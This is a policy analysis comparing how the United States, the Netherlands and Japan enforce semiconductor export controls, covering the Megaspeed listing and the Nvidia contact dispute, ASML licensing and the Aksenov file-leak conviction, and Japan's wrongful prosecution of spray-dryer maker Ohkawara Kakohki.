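Teter defends Nvidia's decision to sell to Megaspeed. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Megaspeed raised no ‘red flags’ during customer review* (2026) quotes him as saying that Nvidia's checks found no warning signs, even though Megaspeed had no revenue and unclear ownership. That is hard to accept, because BIS's published guidance lists a customer with little or no business background as an example of a red flag. For a buyer this large, the owner's identity could also determine whether the sale was legal. Megaspeed rejects the press reports as unsupported by verifiable evidence and has hired outside lawyers to investigate, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026).

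### Two accounts of how the case moved to the Justice Department

The case drew little attention until November 2026, when a personal relationship between Nvidia's chief executive and a former Megaspeed executive became public. On 9 November The New York Times reported, citing unnamed officials, that Nvidia had contacted the agents on the case (summarised in Stanciuc, 2026, *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in*).

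According to this account, Teter emailed the BIS agents in August 2025 and told them that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had given Nvidia permission to contact them about the case. The agents declined to meet and forwarded the emails to Kessler, who told them within hours to follow procedure strictly in handling the case. Some officials still thought the contact broke procedure and might damage the case. Commerce then paused its investigation at the Justice Department's request, and prosecutors took over.

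The joint statement followed eight days later. The departments wrote that they wanted to correct "inaccurate information" in public reporting, but did not identify any.

| | Commerce and Justice departments | The New York Times, citing unnamed officials |
|---|---|---|
| Why the case began | Commerce's own monitoring, in 2024 | Agents suspected smuggling to China |
| Nvidia's contact with agents | No mention | Emails in August 2025, citing Kessler's permission |
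| When Justice took over | After the June 2025 inspection | Later in 2025, after the emails |
| What became of Commerce's work | The departments are "working together" | Commerce paused it at Justice's request |

The accounts mostly agree on events but differ on causes. A transfer in the autumn of 2025 would have come after both the inspection and the emails. Justice Department prosecutors often ask an agency to pause when they open a criminal inquiry, because a parallel civil case can reveal evidence to suspects too early. If the Times is right, the departments left out the emails, which most need explaining.

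The emails can be read in more than one way. Company lawyers regularly talk to agents who have asked for their client's records, and Kessler told the agents in his reply to carry on as normal. But an agent who reads that the head of the agency has approved a company's approach may well take it as pressure, whatever he intended. A defence lawyer could also use the episode to question later decisions in the case. The Straits Times reports that Teter denies intimidating anyone and says he acted in Nvidia's interests.

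By early December 2026 prosecutors had announced no charges against Megaspeed or anyone connected with it. In other chip cases, two or three years usually passed between the start of the alleged scheme and the first charge, so this case is not yet slow by comparison. But outsiders can't tell whether the investigation is proceeding carefully or has stalled.

### Singapore asks for help

American agents could inspect Megaspeed because Singapore's police went with them. Three months later, in September 2025, Singapore asked the United States for help with its own investigation. Singaporean officials say they received "limited information or assistance", according to a Washington Post report of 12 November 2026 that Public Trust Tracker summarises. The Justice Department does not comment on ongoing investigations.

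The request arrived around the time the case was passing from one American department to another. Nobody has publicly explained what happened to the request, but one sent to agents who then had to stop work could easily have gone unanswered. Prosecutors also generally need a judge's permission to give a foreign government evidence gathered through a grand jury, and intelligence agencies may refuse to release what they know.

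Singapore had the customs declarations, the company's local accounts and the power to search its offices. The United States had Nvidia's sales records and possibly intelligence on the owners. Each government could see only part of the route, so a failure to share information hurt both cases. It could also make the next inspection harder to arrange, since American officers work in Singapore only with the Singaporean government's consent.

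BIS then added Singapore and four other countries to its licence requirements for AI chips in November 2026. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong told reporters on 24 November that Singapore's investigation was continuing and that the country did not want to be "used and abused as a conduit", according to a CNBC report that Bot Mutiny relays.

### Who could have blacklisted Megaspeed?

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed the Commerce Department for the delay in listing Megaspeed. *Bessent Blames Lutnick for Not Blacklisting Nvidia Partner Megaspeed* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026), a Reuters report, quotes him as saying that the Treasury, the Pentagon, the State Department and the US Trade Representative's office had favoured a listing "for months". "Commerce has the pen," he said, and he referred questions about the department's internal processes to Commerce itself (Lotz, 2026, *Bessent puts Megaspeed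 heat on Lutnick*). His position was that only Commerce had the power to act (Rogelberg, 2026, *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'*).

The committee's rules don't quite support that. When the Treasury takes part, it, State and Defense have three of the five votes, a majority. The Trade Representative has no seat. If the committee had met without the Treasury, State and Defense would have had two of four votes and needed Energy's support or an appeal to a higher body. Bessent and the other department heads could have taken the matter as far as the President.

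It isn't public whether any department formally proposed adding Megaspeed to the Entity List or whether the committee voted. If nobody proposed it, the other departments share the blame. If the committee voted in favour, Commerce must have held back publication, and Bessent's remark about the pen would be accurate. President Trump, defending Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 16 November, conceded that "he might have delayed it" (Public Trust Tracker). In a joint statement the next day, Commerce and Justice credited the investigation to Commerce's "excellent work" under Lutnick.

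Investigators sometimes have good reason to delay a listing, because it warns suspects, who may then destroy evidence. That reason was weak here, since Megaspeed had known of the investigation since the June 2025 visit at the latest. None of the officials involved has publicly given this reason for the delay.

### The listing of November 2026

BIS filed the rule ten days after Bessent's remarks. *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal* (Revell, 2026) covers the announcement. The rule lists three companies in Malaysia, three in Singapore and one in Thailand, according to Bot Mutiny's reading of the text. Exporters need a licence to supply them with anything subject to US export rules, and BIS will review applications with a presumption of denial. BIS listed "7Road International" as an alias for two of the Megaspeed companies, which fits Cotton's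 account of where the business came from.

The committee relied on the risk of diversion and made no finding that diversion had happened. One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, according to Reuters. Alibaba denies that Apex ever diverted restricted chips and says it will use all legal avenues. Few legal avenues exist beyond a request to the committee, which would have to approve it unanimously.

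The listing came too late to change much for AI chips. Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months earlier, and exporters had needed a licence for such chips in all three countries since 19 November. But the listing binds everyone, while Nvidia's "no sell" list applied only to Nvidia, so a distributor or second-hand dealer could have gone on supplying Megaspeed without knowing about it. The listing also covers spare parts, networking equipment and ordinary computers.

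Shilov (2026), in *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, points to a possible gap. American rules apply to a chip made in Taiwan only when it falls under one of the foreign direct product rules. One of these covers the strongest AI chips wherever they go, but for weaker chips BIS has to attach a special footnote to a company's Entity List entry. Without it, a listed company could lawfully receive some foreign-made chips below the performance thresholds.

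### Capacity, coordination and political choice

The allegations in these cases have different causes and would need different remedies. The table classifies them without assuming that they are true.

| Alleged failing | Who alleges it | Official reply | Kind of failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce did not publish more than 100 approved listings | Unnamed sources | Commerce enforces its rules aggressively | Political choice |
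| Commerce delayed listing Megaspeed | Bessent | Trump concedes a possible delay | Political choice, perhaps coordination |
| Kessler let Nvidia approach the agents | Unnamed officials | Kessler told agents to go by the book | Political choice |
| Commerce's investigation stopped when Justice took over | Unnamed officials | The departments work together | Coordination |
| Washington gave Singapore little help | Singaporean officials | No comment | Coordination |
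| Commerce failed to act on evidence of smuggling | Former Commerce officials | Commerce acted by the book | Unclear |

The last allegation comes from CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026), in which former officials also describe "chaos" and "micromanaging". Too few agents, too many cases or leaders who insist on deciding everything could each cause such inaction, so it is hard to tell the cause from this testimony without the case files.

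A shortage of staff is a poor explanation for the gap in listings. The committee had reportedly approved more than 100 companies for listing, so the slow part of the work was done. Even after losing about a fifth of its staff, BIS listed seven companies within ten days of a cabinet member's public complaint. Its leaders could have acted months earlier if they had wanted to.

Capacity may have mattered more at the start of the case. At least five months, and perhaps well over a year, passed between the opening of the investigation and the first reported inspection. During that time, BIS had at most three officers in Singapore to cover a region where Megaspeed alone may have bought thousands of servers. With more officers, BIS might have carried out an inspection before the last shipments. More officers would not have helped if the chips never left Malaysia and the Chinese customers only used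 them remotely, because the rules did not cover remote use until November 2026.

Poor coordination is the cheapest of these failings to fix. When a case moves to prosecutors, someone has to stay responsible for foreign requests and for deciding whether to list the company in the meantime. The two departments already have a joint strike force for smuggling cases, and could give it that job without new money from Congress. Political choices are harder to correct from inside the agency. Congress could set a deadline for publishing the committee's decisions, or require Commerce to report each decision it withholds and why. A President could still overrule the committee to protect a trade deal, but would have to do so on the record.

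## The Netherlands: licensing one dominant exporter

Dutch officials mostly have to watch one company, while American officials have to follow large numbers of small chips through long chains of resellers. ASML, based in Veldhoven, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which the most advanced chips need. It is also the leading maker of immersion machines, an older type that shines deep ultraviolet light through a film of water. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China, so the difficult licensing decisions concern immersion machines and their upkeep.

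### An EU list and a Dutch one

The EU's 2021 dual-use regulation applies directly in every member state. Companies need a licence to export anything on its common list from the EU, and each member state issues its own licences. The list covers more than 1,800 products, according to the European Commission's report on the controls in 2024, *Verslag van de Commissie aan het Europees Parlement en de Raad* (2026). The Commission takes most of them from lists that groups of governments agree by consensus, such as the Wassenaar Arrangement on arms and dual-use goods. Russia belongs to that group, which makes new controls hard to agree.

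EUV machines were already on the common list when the American chip controls began, but immersion machines were not. The Dutch government therefore used Article 9 of the regulation, which lets a member state control unlisted goods for reasons of public security. It published the rule, *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), in the Staatscourant, the government gazette. Officials can attach conditions to a licence and can withdraw it if the exporter gave false information or broke the conditions, or if foreign and security policy requires it. In January 2024 ASML announced that the government had partly revoked a licence for two immersion models, which affected a few customers in China.

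The government has changed the rules five times since.

| In force | Change |
|---|---|
| 1 September 2023 | Licence requirement for the most advanced chipmaking equipment |
| 7 September 2024 | More equipment added |
| 1 December 2024 | Second Dutch measure, on other chip, quantum and 3D-printing technology |
| 1 April 2025 | Licence requirement widened again |
| November 2025 | Second measure withdrawn; new equipment list for the first |
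| March 2026 | General licence NL900, which came with the second measure, withdrawn |

The withdrawals seem to remove redundant rules. The government dropped the second measure in Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (2025), probably because the EU's common list had by then absorbed most of its contents. After each change, ASML and the licensing officers have to check again which products need a licence. But licences granted before a change stay under the old rules, as Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024) provides. This saves the officers work but can delay the full effect of a stricter rule.

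### Who decides and who investigates

| Body | Task |
|---|---|
| Foreign ministry | Sets policy and decides politically sensitive applications |
| CDIU, part of Customs | Receives all applications and decides routine ones |
| Joint counter-proliferation unit of the civilian and military intelligence services | Supplies intelligence on buyers and procurement networks |
| Team POSS, part of Customs | Investigates shipments that customs officers have stopped |
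| FIOD, the fiscal investigation service | Carries out criminal investigations |
| Public prosecutors | Bring cases to court |

ASML applies for export licences to the CDIU, which issues them in the trade minister's name. According to the foreign ministry's annual report, *Het Nederlandse exportcontrolebeleid in 2024*, the CDIU normally decides alone when the destination belongs to the international group that controls the product. It always passes politically sensitive cases to the ministry, which surely include immersion machines for Chinese chip factories. Officials consider the product, the buyer, the country and whether the stated use is believable. They record refusals in an EU database, and other member states must consult them before licensing a similar sale.

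Exporters can also ask the CDIU whether a product needs a licence, or submit a trial application before they sign a contract. The Netherlands granted 855 dual-use licences in 2024 and refused 13 applications, but trial applications probably keep some hopeless cases out of these figures.

The minister can require a licence for a single transaction in unlisted goods if someone supplies information that the buyer will use them for weapons of mass destruction, or for military purposes in a country under an arms embargo. The Dutch granted five such licences in 2024.

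### A rough estimate of the licensing staff

Under general Dutch administrative law, an authority has eight weeks to make most decisions, unless it tells the applicant that it needs longer. Whether the licensing staff can meet that deadline depends mainly on how long the few large cases take.

In 2024, Dutch officials decided 868 dual-use applications and about 1,500 for military goods, or about 2,370 in all, compared with the 30,500 that BIS handled in fiscal 2025. The formula used earlier for BIS gives a rough estimate of how many officers the Dutch caseload requires, again using 1,700 working hours a year and assumed hours per application.

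| Case | Officers needed |
|---|---|
| 6 hours for every application | 8 |
| 80 hours for each global dual-use licence, 6 for the rest | 16 |
| 200 hours for each global dual-use licence, 6 for the rest | 30 |

Even the last case needs fewer officers than the 108 in the starting case for BIS. The estimate leaves out trial applications, classification requests and notices of military goods passing through the country. Customs received 2,038 of these notices in the first ten months of 2025. The estimate also leaves out the policy staff in The Hague, who have become busier. The number of parliamentary documents on export control rose from 50 in 2020 to 175 in 2024, and ministry officials draft the answers to MPs' questions.

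Suzanne Kröger, an opposition MP, complained to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that the ministry's monthly licence figures had not been updated for months, since the summer of 2025. The delay could reflect a staff shortage or simply a low priority.

### What it means that ASML dominates

An individual licence covers one export to one user, while a global licence covers many shipments, often to several countries. To get a global licence, a company must have an internal compliance programme that the government has approved, and it then screens each transaction itself for undesirable uses.

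| Type of dual-use licence, 2024 | Number | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | 611 | €352 million |
| Global | 186 | €32.8 billion |
| Transfers within the EU | 53 | €1.1 billion |
| Imposed on unlisted goods | 5 | €7 million |

Global licences made up about 96 percent of the value of Dutch licences. The Netherlands accounted for about nine-tenths of the €36.5 billion in global licences granted across the EU that year, although it issued only about 3 percent of the EU's individual licences. Licence values are rough because companies usually estimate in advance what they will ship. Actual Dutch dual-use exports to the ten largest destinations came to €13.4 billion.

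The government doesn't name the companies behind these figures, but ASML must account for most of the value. South Korea, the United States and Taiwan, where Samsung, Intel and TSMC run their most advanced factories, received over four-fifths of that €13.4 billion. No other Dutch exporter of controlled goods sells on that scale.

Dutch export control relies mainly on approving a few compliance programmes and then checking whether the companies follow them. This suits a small office, since officials can get to know ASML's products, staff and customers well, but it leaves most of the evidence with ASML. If an employee enters the wrong end user or misclassifies a part, officials will find out only if ASML reports the mistake or someone audits the files.

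In February 2023, ASML itself disclosed that a former employee in China had taken technical data. It said this might have broken export control rules and informed the authorities.

Outsiders can't check much. The annual report puts Dutch dual-use exports to China at €250 million in 2024, about the price of three or four of ASML's newer immersion machines. ASML's own sales to China that year were around €10 billion. Much of the difference probably consists of older machines that needed no licence, but some may come from how the government reports. The annual report notes that the Dutch measure on chipmaking equipment carries no reporting duty like the one in the EU regulation. Yet the Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken (2025) told the television programme Nieuwsuur that its published lists were complete and included every licence for China. Both statements can be true if the ministry publishes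 these licences voluntarily. If it meant only licences under the EU regulation, the most contested sales are missing from the lists.

### Machines already in China

A lithography machine needs spare parts, software updates and skilled engineers for as long as it runs, so a government that controls servicing has influence over machines sold years ago. The Dutch measure covers technology as well as goods, so it can apply to listed parts and technical data that ASML sends from the Netherlands. It gives the government less control over an engineer who already lives in China and repairs a machine with locally stocked parts.

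Ministers can also restrict servicing without writing a new rule, by letting licences run out. Bloomberg reported in August 2024 that the government would probably not renew some of ASML's licences for servicing and spare parts in China when they expired at the end of that year. Some servicing evidently continues, because an American bill would now target it. Ma (2026), in *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, says the bill covers both the sale and the servicing of immersion machines. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told MPs that the bill went "far, far too far" and could end ASML's business in China, according to Quell (2026), in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*.

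One argument for letting ASML continue some servicing is that it helps enforcement. ASML's engineers see which machines a factory has, whether it has moved them and roughly how hard it uses them, which is probably more than any Dutch official sees. If ASML had to withdraw, the machines would gradually work less well, but the Dutch government would lose its best source of information about them. How much that loss matters depends on whether ASML passes on what its engineers see and whether Dutch officials ask for it.

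### The audit of customs checks

In May 2026 the Dutch national audit office, the Algemene Rekenkamer, published its *Verantwoordingsonderzoek*, which examines controls on military and dual-use goods passing through the Netherlands. The auditors rated the policy "matig", or moderate, the middle grade of five. They looked at transit rather than ASML's exports, but they also examined the software that customs uses to choose both transit and export shipments for inspection.

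Customs compares every declaration with thousands of risk profiles, which are simple rules about details such as the product code, sender and country. Several hundred concern military and dual-use goods. Most of the profiles that the auditors studied closely produced at most one hit in 2024. Customs had set up one profile wrongly, so all but one of its hits were mistakes. Another had 31 hits, some of which customs considered justified. When customs evaluated the profiles, it counted hits and inspections but didn't look at what the inspectors had found.

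The agency made 500 more checks in 2024 than it had promised the foreign ministry, and in the first half of 2025 it reached 97 percent of its target. But an agency can evidently meet an inspection target without knowing whether it inspects the right shipments, and hiring more inspectors would not solve that problem.

The trade minister told MPs that officers sometimes fail to carry out checks triggered by the profiles, because customs has too few people for the volume of goods (Tweede Kamer, *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden*, 2026). Team POSS closed 186 investigations of stopped shipments in 2025, covering both sanctions and export controls.

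| Outcome of POSS investigations, 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Shipment followed the rules | 142 |
| Breach, ended with a warning | 34 |
| Passed to prosecutors | 10 |

Customs has promised to set quality targets for the profiles and evaluate them more strictly. At the end of August 2026 the government sent parliament a confidential letter about how the profiles work.

These gaps matter little for a new lithography machine, which nobody could get past customs under a false description, but they matter more for parts and for AI chips passing through Rotterdam or Schiphol. Dual-use goods in transit normally need neither a licence nor a notice to customs, so the government doesn't know which ones pass through, where they go or who will use them. The minister rejected a duty to report them, partly on capacity grounds, arguing that it would take up an enormous share of customs' capacity and be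 almost impossible to enforce. The minister also made a political choice about trade, arguing that the duty would drive it to other European ports.

### The engineer who sent files to Russia

The best-known Dutch chip case involved stolen trade secrets, not a shipment. On 10 July 2025 the Rotterdam District Court sentenced German Aksenov, a 43-year-old Russian, to three years in prison. He had worked for several semiconductor companies between 2015 and 2024, including ASML and the Dutch chip manufacturer NXP, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-ASML Staffer Gets 3 Years in Jail for Stealing Trade Secrets* (2025).

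A Dutch man sentenced to prison for leaking semiconductor designs to Russia had used his access to an employer's network for more than four years to download files he did not need for his work, according to the court's statement (NV's *Prison time for Dutch man who leaked semiconductor designs to Russia*, 2025). From January 2023 to August 2024 he shared files with a person in Russia through Google Drive and Telegram (Duane Morris' *Netherlands*, 2025). The files contained information on setting up microchip production lines.

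Prosecutors also alleged that he had carried files on USB sticks to Moscow for contacts in the FSB, the Russian security service, but the court acquitted him of taking files there in person. He denied being a spy and said he had kept the documents to maintain his professional knowledge, according to Reuters' *Former ASML employee gets jail sentence for leaking tech files* (2025). The judges gave him a shorter sentence partly because nobody had paid him.

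The court convicted him of stealing trade secrets and of breaking the EU's sanctions against Russia, which forbid this kind of technical assistance. Prosecutors therefore did not need the Dutch rule on chipmaking equipment. If he had sent the same files to China, which is not under comparable sanctions, prosecutors would have had to show that the files contained controlled technology or rely on the theft alone.

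Investigators found copied files at his home. They must have suspected him before the search, but it is unclear why. Customs can't have noticed anything, because he sent the files over the internet. An employer might have spotted the downloads, but only after years of them. Or an intelligence service might have been watching his contact in Russia, in which case the companies' own security had failed to stop him. Either way, the licensing system played no part in catching him.

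Dutch courts also punish ordinary smuggling. In May 2025 the Court of Appeal in The Hague gave an 18-month prison sentence to a man who ran a company that sent dual-use electronics to Russia, mainly through the Maldives, according to Chambers' *Sanctions 2026*.

### Is a small agency enough?

Licensing ASML's exports is probably enough to control sales of complete new machines. An immersion lithography machine costs tens of millions of euros, takes several lorries to move and has to be installed by specialists, who usually work for ASML. A shell company in Malaysia could not easily buy one and pass it on without ASML finding out. If the government refuses a licence, the sale doesn't happen, so hiring more inspectors would add little.

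ASML also has more reason than a small reseller of AI servers to keep honest records, because it needs Dutch licences to deliver its most valuable machines to South Korea, Taiwan and the United States. Lying about one Chinese factory would put that much larger business at risk.

But honest companies make mistakes, as Applied Materials did when its compliance staff misread American law. If ASML's staff made a similar error, a Dutch office that relied on the company's classifications might not notice for years. To find it, the government would need a few people with the time to go through ASML's files and enough knowledge of the machines to question its engineers. Such people are hard to hire because ASML is their obvious employer in the Netherlands.

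The Dutch government knows least about what a factory does with a machine after delivery. Chip manufacturers can expose the same layer several times to print finer circuits than an immersion machine can print in one pass, so a factory that promised to make ordinary chips could later make advanced ones on the same equipment. ASML might notice, but it may be reluctant to report a customer. Otherwise the government depends on intelligence or on someone taking apart the finished chips.

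It is less clear whether that intelligence has to be American. The Dutch intelligence services have their own counter-proliferation unit. The foreign ministry told the auditors that it rarely imposes licences on dual-use goods in transit without specific intelligence, but it did not say where that intelligence comes from. The United States collects far more on China than the Netherlands can, so Dutch officials very likely use American reports. That would leave them poorly placed to judge an American request to block a sale when the evidence for it also comes from the United States.

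Visits to the factories would give Dutch officials evidence of their own. The ministry told the auditors that it makes no checks abroad on military goods that have passed through the Netherlands under transit licences, for diplomatic reasons and because it lacks capacity. A ministry without inspectors for military goods is unlikely to have them for chip factories. A handful of trained inspectors could cover the Chinese factories that use the most advanced immersion machines, but each visit would need China's consent, and the Dutch government would have to be willing to ask for it.

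## Japan: licensing by the trade ministry, investigation by the police

Japan's trade ministry, METI, has to understand many more kinds of machine than the Dutch licensing office, because Japanese companies such as Tokyo Electron, Screen and Nikon sell equipment for most stages of chipmaking, not only lithography. The police, rather than METI, investigate suspected crimes. In their best-documented recent case, which concerned a machine for making powders, the state ended up paying damages to the exporter, partly because nobody had settled what one word in the rule meant.

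### The Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act

Under the 1949 Act, exporters need METI's permission to send listed goods abroad (article 48) or to pass on listed technology (article 25). A cabinet order names the types of goods, a METI ordinance sets their technical specifications, and METI notices explain the wording. Exporters check their own products against these texts and apply only if they conclude that a product is listed.

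METI can change an ordinance without a vote in parliament. In May 2023 it used one to add 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment to its export controls, effective 23 July. METI defines each kind by the technology the equipment uses or by a performance threshold, according to CSIS's *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, a translation of the official documents. The table follows the breakdown in IEA's *Export controls on items for the manufacturing of semiconductors* (2024).

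| Step in chipmaking | Kinds controlled | What the equipment does |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning | 3 | Removes particles and residue from the silicon wafer |
| Deposition | 11 | Lays down thin films of material |
| Annealing | 1 | Heats the wafer to change the properties of its layers |
| Lithography | 4 | Prints the circuit pattern |
| Etching | 3 | Removes unwanted material |
| Inspection | 1 | Finds defects |

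The list does not mention China. Exporters need a licence for every destination, but METI allows a simpler procedure for 42 countries and territories, including the United States, South Korea and Taiwan, according to Hogan Lovells' *Japan’s New Chip Equipment Export Rules Take Effect*. China is not one of them, so sales to Chinese factories go through the ordinary procedure, and officials can tighten or relax their treatment of China without changing the text.

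METI has since extended the controls several times. In May 2025 it added goods and technologies that it classes as important or emerging (METI, *外為令及び輸出貿易管理令等（重要・新興品目等）の改正の概要について*, 2025). In February 2026 it added peptide synthesisers, certain metal powders and some programmable modules.

METI can also require a licence for unlisted goods, under a catch-all rule, when the buyer or the intended use is worrying. In October 2025 it widened the part of this rule that deals with conventional weapons, and acted against goods that reach a dangerous buyer through a trusted country (METI, *外為令等（補完的輸出規制等）の改正の概要について*, 2025). The ministry now publishes a list of foreign users of concern for conventional weapons as well, according to CISTEC's review of the year's policy, *日本の安全保障貿易管理・経済安全保障政策の動向* (2025).

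### Ministry, customs, police and CISTEC

In 2024 METI reorganised its export control bureau, which had also handled economic cooperation, and gave it a name that emphasises security, the Trade and Economic Security Bureau.

| Body | Task |
|---|---|
| METI's security trade control division | Sets policy and interprets the rules |
| METI's licensing division | Decides applications |
| METI's inspection office | Inspects exporters, handles breaches and deals with the police |
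| Customs | Checks export declarations and cargo |
| Security bureaus of the police | Investigate suspected crimes |
| Public prosecutors | Bring charges |
| CISTEC | Publishes guidance that helps companies classify their goods |

The Center for Information on Security Trade Control (CISTEC) is a private foundation that works closely with METI, the trade ministry. Its guidance saves officials a good deal of explaining, but many exporters rely on it even though it has no legal force. Committees of CISTEC's member companies also ask the ministry to change rules that they find unclear.

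In July 2025 METI was still taking companies' questions mainly by email, which it justified as protection against infection. That month the Japan Foreign Trade Council (2025), which represents trading companies, asked the ministry to bring back face-to-face consultations. The council says officials mostly reply by citing the law and ask detailed questions only once a company has applied, so applicants have to replace documents and customers wait longer. Short meetings before companies apply would probably save time on both sides, but officials with technical knowledge would have to be free to hold them.

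### Compliance programmes and bulk licences

METI reduces its licensing work with bulk licences, which resemble the Dutch global licences. Since June 2005 a company has needed an internal compliance programme to get a bulk licence. Each July, companies with registered programmes also send METI a self-assessment checklist, which the ministry revised in 2025 to cut paperwork.

The ministry inspects mainly these companies. METI's *外為法法令遵守立入検査の結果について* (2025), its report on fiscal 2024 inspections, describes officials going through the checklist with the company and looking at its documents, sometimes by video call. An inspection ends with no findings, a request for improvements, or a serious finding, which covers broken rules, false statements and programmes that exist only on paper. If the company doesn't act on the findings, METI may refuse its next checklist.

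Bulk licences can save METI work. Suppose an equipment maker sends 2,000 consignments of spare parts a year to factories in Taiwan and South Korea, and each individual licence takes an officer 3 hours. Licensing every consignment separately would take 6,000 hours, or about 3.5 officers working 1,700 hours a year. If one bulk licence and a yearly inspection took 120 hours, METI would need less than a tenth of an officer. For twenty such companies, it would need about 71 officers to issue individual licences, or 1.4 to issue bulk licences and carry out the inspections.

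In return, officials give up reviewing each sale and, as in the Netherlands, may not notice when a company misclassifies a product. Inspectors who visit the company's offices also learn little about where its machines are now.

METI has been widening the use of bulk licences. In 2025 it extended one type to pressure gauges for chipmaking, and to machine tools bound for certain countries if they carry a device that detects relocation, according to METI's *外為法の安全保障貿易管理に係る改正* (2025). Such a device replaces part of an inspector's work, much as location checks on AI chips would.

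### How METI deals with breaches

Unlicensed export of listed goods can lead to prison, and METI can ban a company from exporting. In practice, the ministry almost always takes milder action. The table combines METI's *外為法違反事案の分析結果について* (2024) and *外為法違反事案の分析結果について* (2025), which analyze the breaches it closed in fiscal 2023 and fiscal 2024 (ending March 2025), respectively.

| Outcome | Fiscal 2023 | Fiscal 2024 |
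|---|---|---|
| Administrative sanction | 0% | 0% |
| Warning | 3% | 0% |
| Written caution | 3% | 5% |
| Oral caution | 15% | 26% |
| Company explains the cause and promises to prevent a repeat | 79% | 69% |

METI reserves sanctions and warnings for deliberate, serious breaches, and it issued neither in fiscal 2024. It may have found only mistakes, but inspections that rely mostly on company records will find far more mistakes than frauds, since a fraudulent company doesn't write down what it did. The figures are also shares, so they don't show how many breaches METI dealt with.

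Companies without a registered programme accounted for 71 percent of the breaches in fiscal 2024, up from 67 percent the year before. Of the offenders, 64 percent had no more than 300 employees. The 71 percent figure does not show that programmes work, because it depends on how many exporters have one. If 1,000 exporters had a programme and 9,000 did not, 100 breaches would mean 2.9 per 100 companies with a programme and only 0.8 per 100 without. Even that would not show that programmes fail, because companies with them probably export more listed goods. To judge whether programmes work, METI would have to compare each group's breaches with its number of controlled shipments.

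### The Ohkawara Kakohki case

Ohkawara Kakohki is Japan's leading maker of spray dryers, which spray a liquid into hot air to turn it into powder. Manufacturers use them for instant coffee, detergent and battery materials, but they could also turn deadly bacteria into powder. In 2012 the Australia Group, an informal body of governments that coordinates controls on chemical and biological weapons, agreed to control certain spray dryers. Japan began controlling them in October 2013.

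The rule covers a dryer if it meets three conditions. The first two are numerical limits on evaporation and particle size, which the company accepted that its machines met. The third is that users can sterilise or disinfect the inside without taking the machine apart. Users who had to take it apart first would risk infecting themselves, which would make the dryer a poor tool for a weapons programme.

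The Australia Group defines disinfection as the use of germ-killing chemicals. METI translated "disinfection" as *sakkin*, or "killing germs", which neither export law nor Japan's official pharmaceutical standards define. Its explanatory notice left out the reference to chemicals. The Tokyo High Court described in its judgment how far interpretations differed.

| Reading | Methods that count | Microbes that matter |
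|---|---|---|
| Australia Group | Germ-killing chemicals | No limit to particular species |
| METI's notice of 2013 | Physical methods or chemicals, for sterilising and disinfecting together | Unclear |
| Tokyo police | Any method, including hot air | One listed species is enough |
| Tokyo High Court, 2025 | Germ-killing chemicals | No limit to particular species |

The police interpreted the rule to mean that a spray dryer needed a licence if its own heater could kill one dangerous species of microbe while the dryer ran empty. Most spray dryers blow hot air, so this interpretation could cover many ordinary machines.

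The security bureau of the Tokyo police began investigating the company in 2017 over a dryer it had sold the year before to a Chinese subsidiary of BASF, the German chemical company. Officers met METI officials 13 times between October 2017 and February 2018. According to the officers' notes, the officials said that the ordinance was defective, that no other country counted hot air, and that a dryer has many spots that stay cool. As late as 2 February, the officials did not think the evidence showed that the dryer met the rule's criteria.

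Six days later the officials accepted a police search and agreed that the dryer might be covered. The company alleges that the head of the security bureau had lobbied senior METI officials, but the Tokyo government denies this. The court found no explanation in the meeting records of how the ministry had resolved its doubts. That August the police sent METI a formal question, and the ministry answered that the dryer appeared to need a licence, based on the material the police had supplied.

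The company did not know how the police read the rule. On 21 February 2018, between the last two meetings, it shipped a second dryer to South Korea, and the police later arrested its executives again over that shipment. It had exported about 60 dryers since the rule took effect, each with a form stating why it needed no licence, and METI had raised no objection. Only one Japanese manufacturer was known to have applied for a licence, as a precaution. If the police were right about the rule, METI would have missed years of illegal exports by most of the industry.

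### Arrests, tests and the withdrawal of charges

Officers searched the company in October 2018 and questioned about 50 people connected with it in 291 sessions. If two officers spent half a day on each session, the questioning alone took about 1.4 years of one officer's working time.

In December 2018 two of those questioned, including a director, explained that the small ports that hold the gauges would stay cool because hot air could not flow through them. The police had chosen where to measure by showing general drawings to other companies. One officer urged his superiors to run more tests, but they refused.

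Police arrested the president, another director and an adviser on 11 March 2020, and prosecutors charged them and the company that month. On 28 March, employees began measuring the temperature themselves. In later tests, the coolest port reached 53°C in one model and about 59°C in the other, even with air entering the machine at 250°C. Live *E. coli* survived nine hours of heating.

Judges repeatedly refused bail. The adviser, who in 2012 had asked METI and CISTEC to define *sakkin* clearly, learned in October 2020 that he had cancer. That month a judge refused him bail again, allowing only temporary release for treatment. He died on 7 February 2021, two days after the other two men left detention after almost eleven months.

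The prosecutor who took over the trial then repeated the measurements and got similar results. On 30 July 2021, four days before the first hearing, prosecutors asked to withdraw the charges because they doubted they could prove the dryers needed a licence.

The company, the two surviving men and the adviser's family sued. On 28 May 2025 the High Court ordered the Tokyo government to pay about ¥166 million (a little over $1 million) plus interest, and made the national government jointly liable for almost all of it. The judges held that the police had no reasonable basis for the arrests, because they had skipped an obvious test and kept to an unsound reading of the rule after METI pointed out its weaknesses. They also found that an officer had misled the director about what the rule meant to get an admission.

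The lower court had treated METI's interpretation as authoritative. The High Court disagreed, holding that no ministry has final authority over what a law means and that courts should read an unclear criminal rule narrowly. Neither government appealed.

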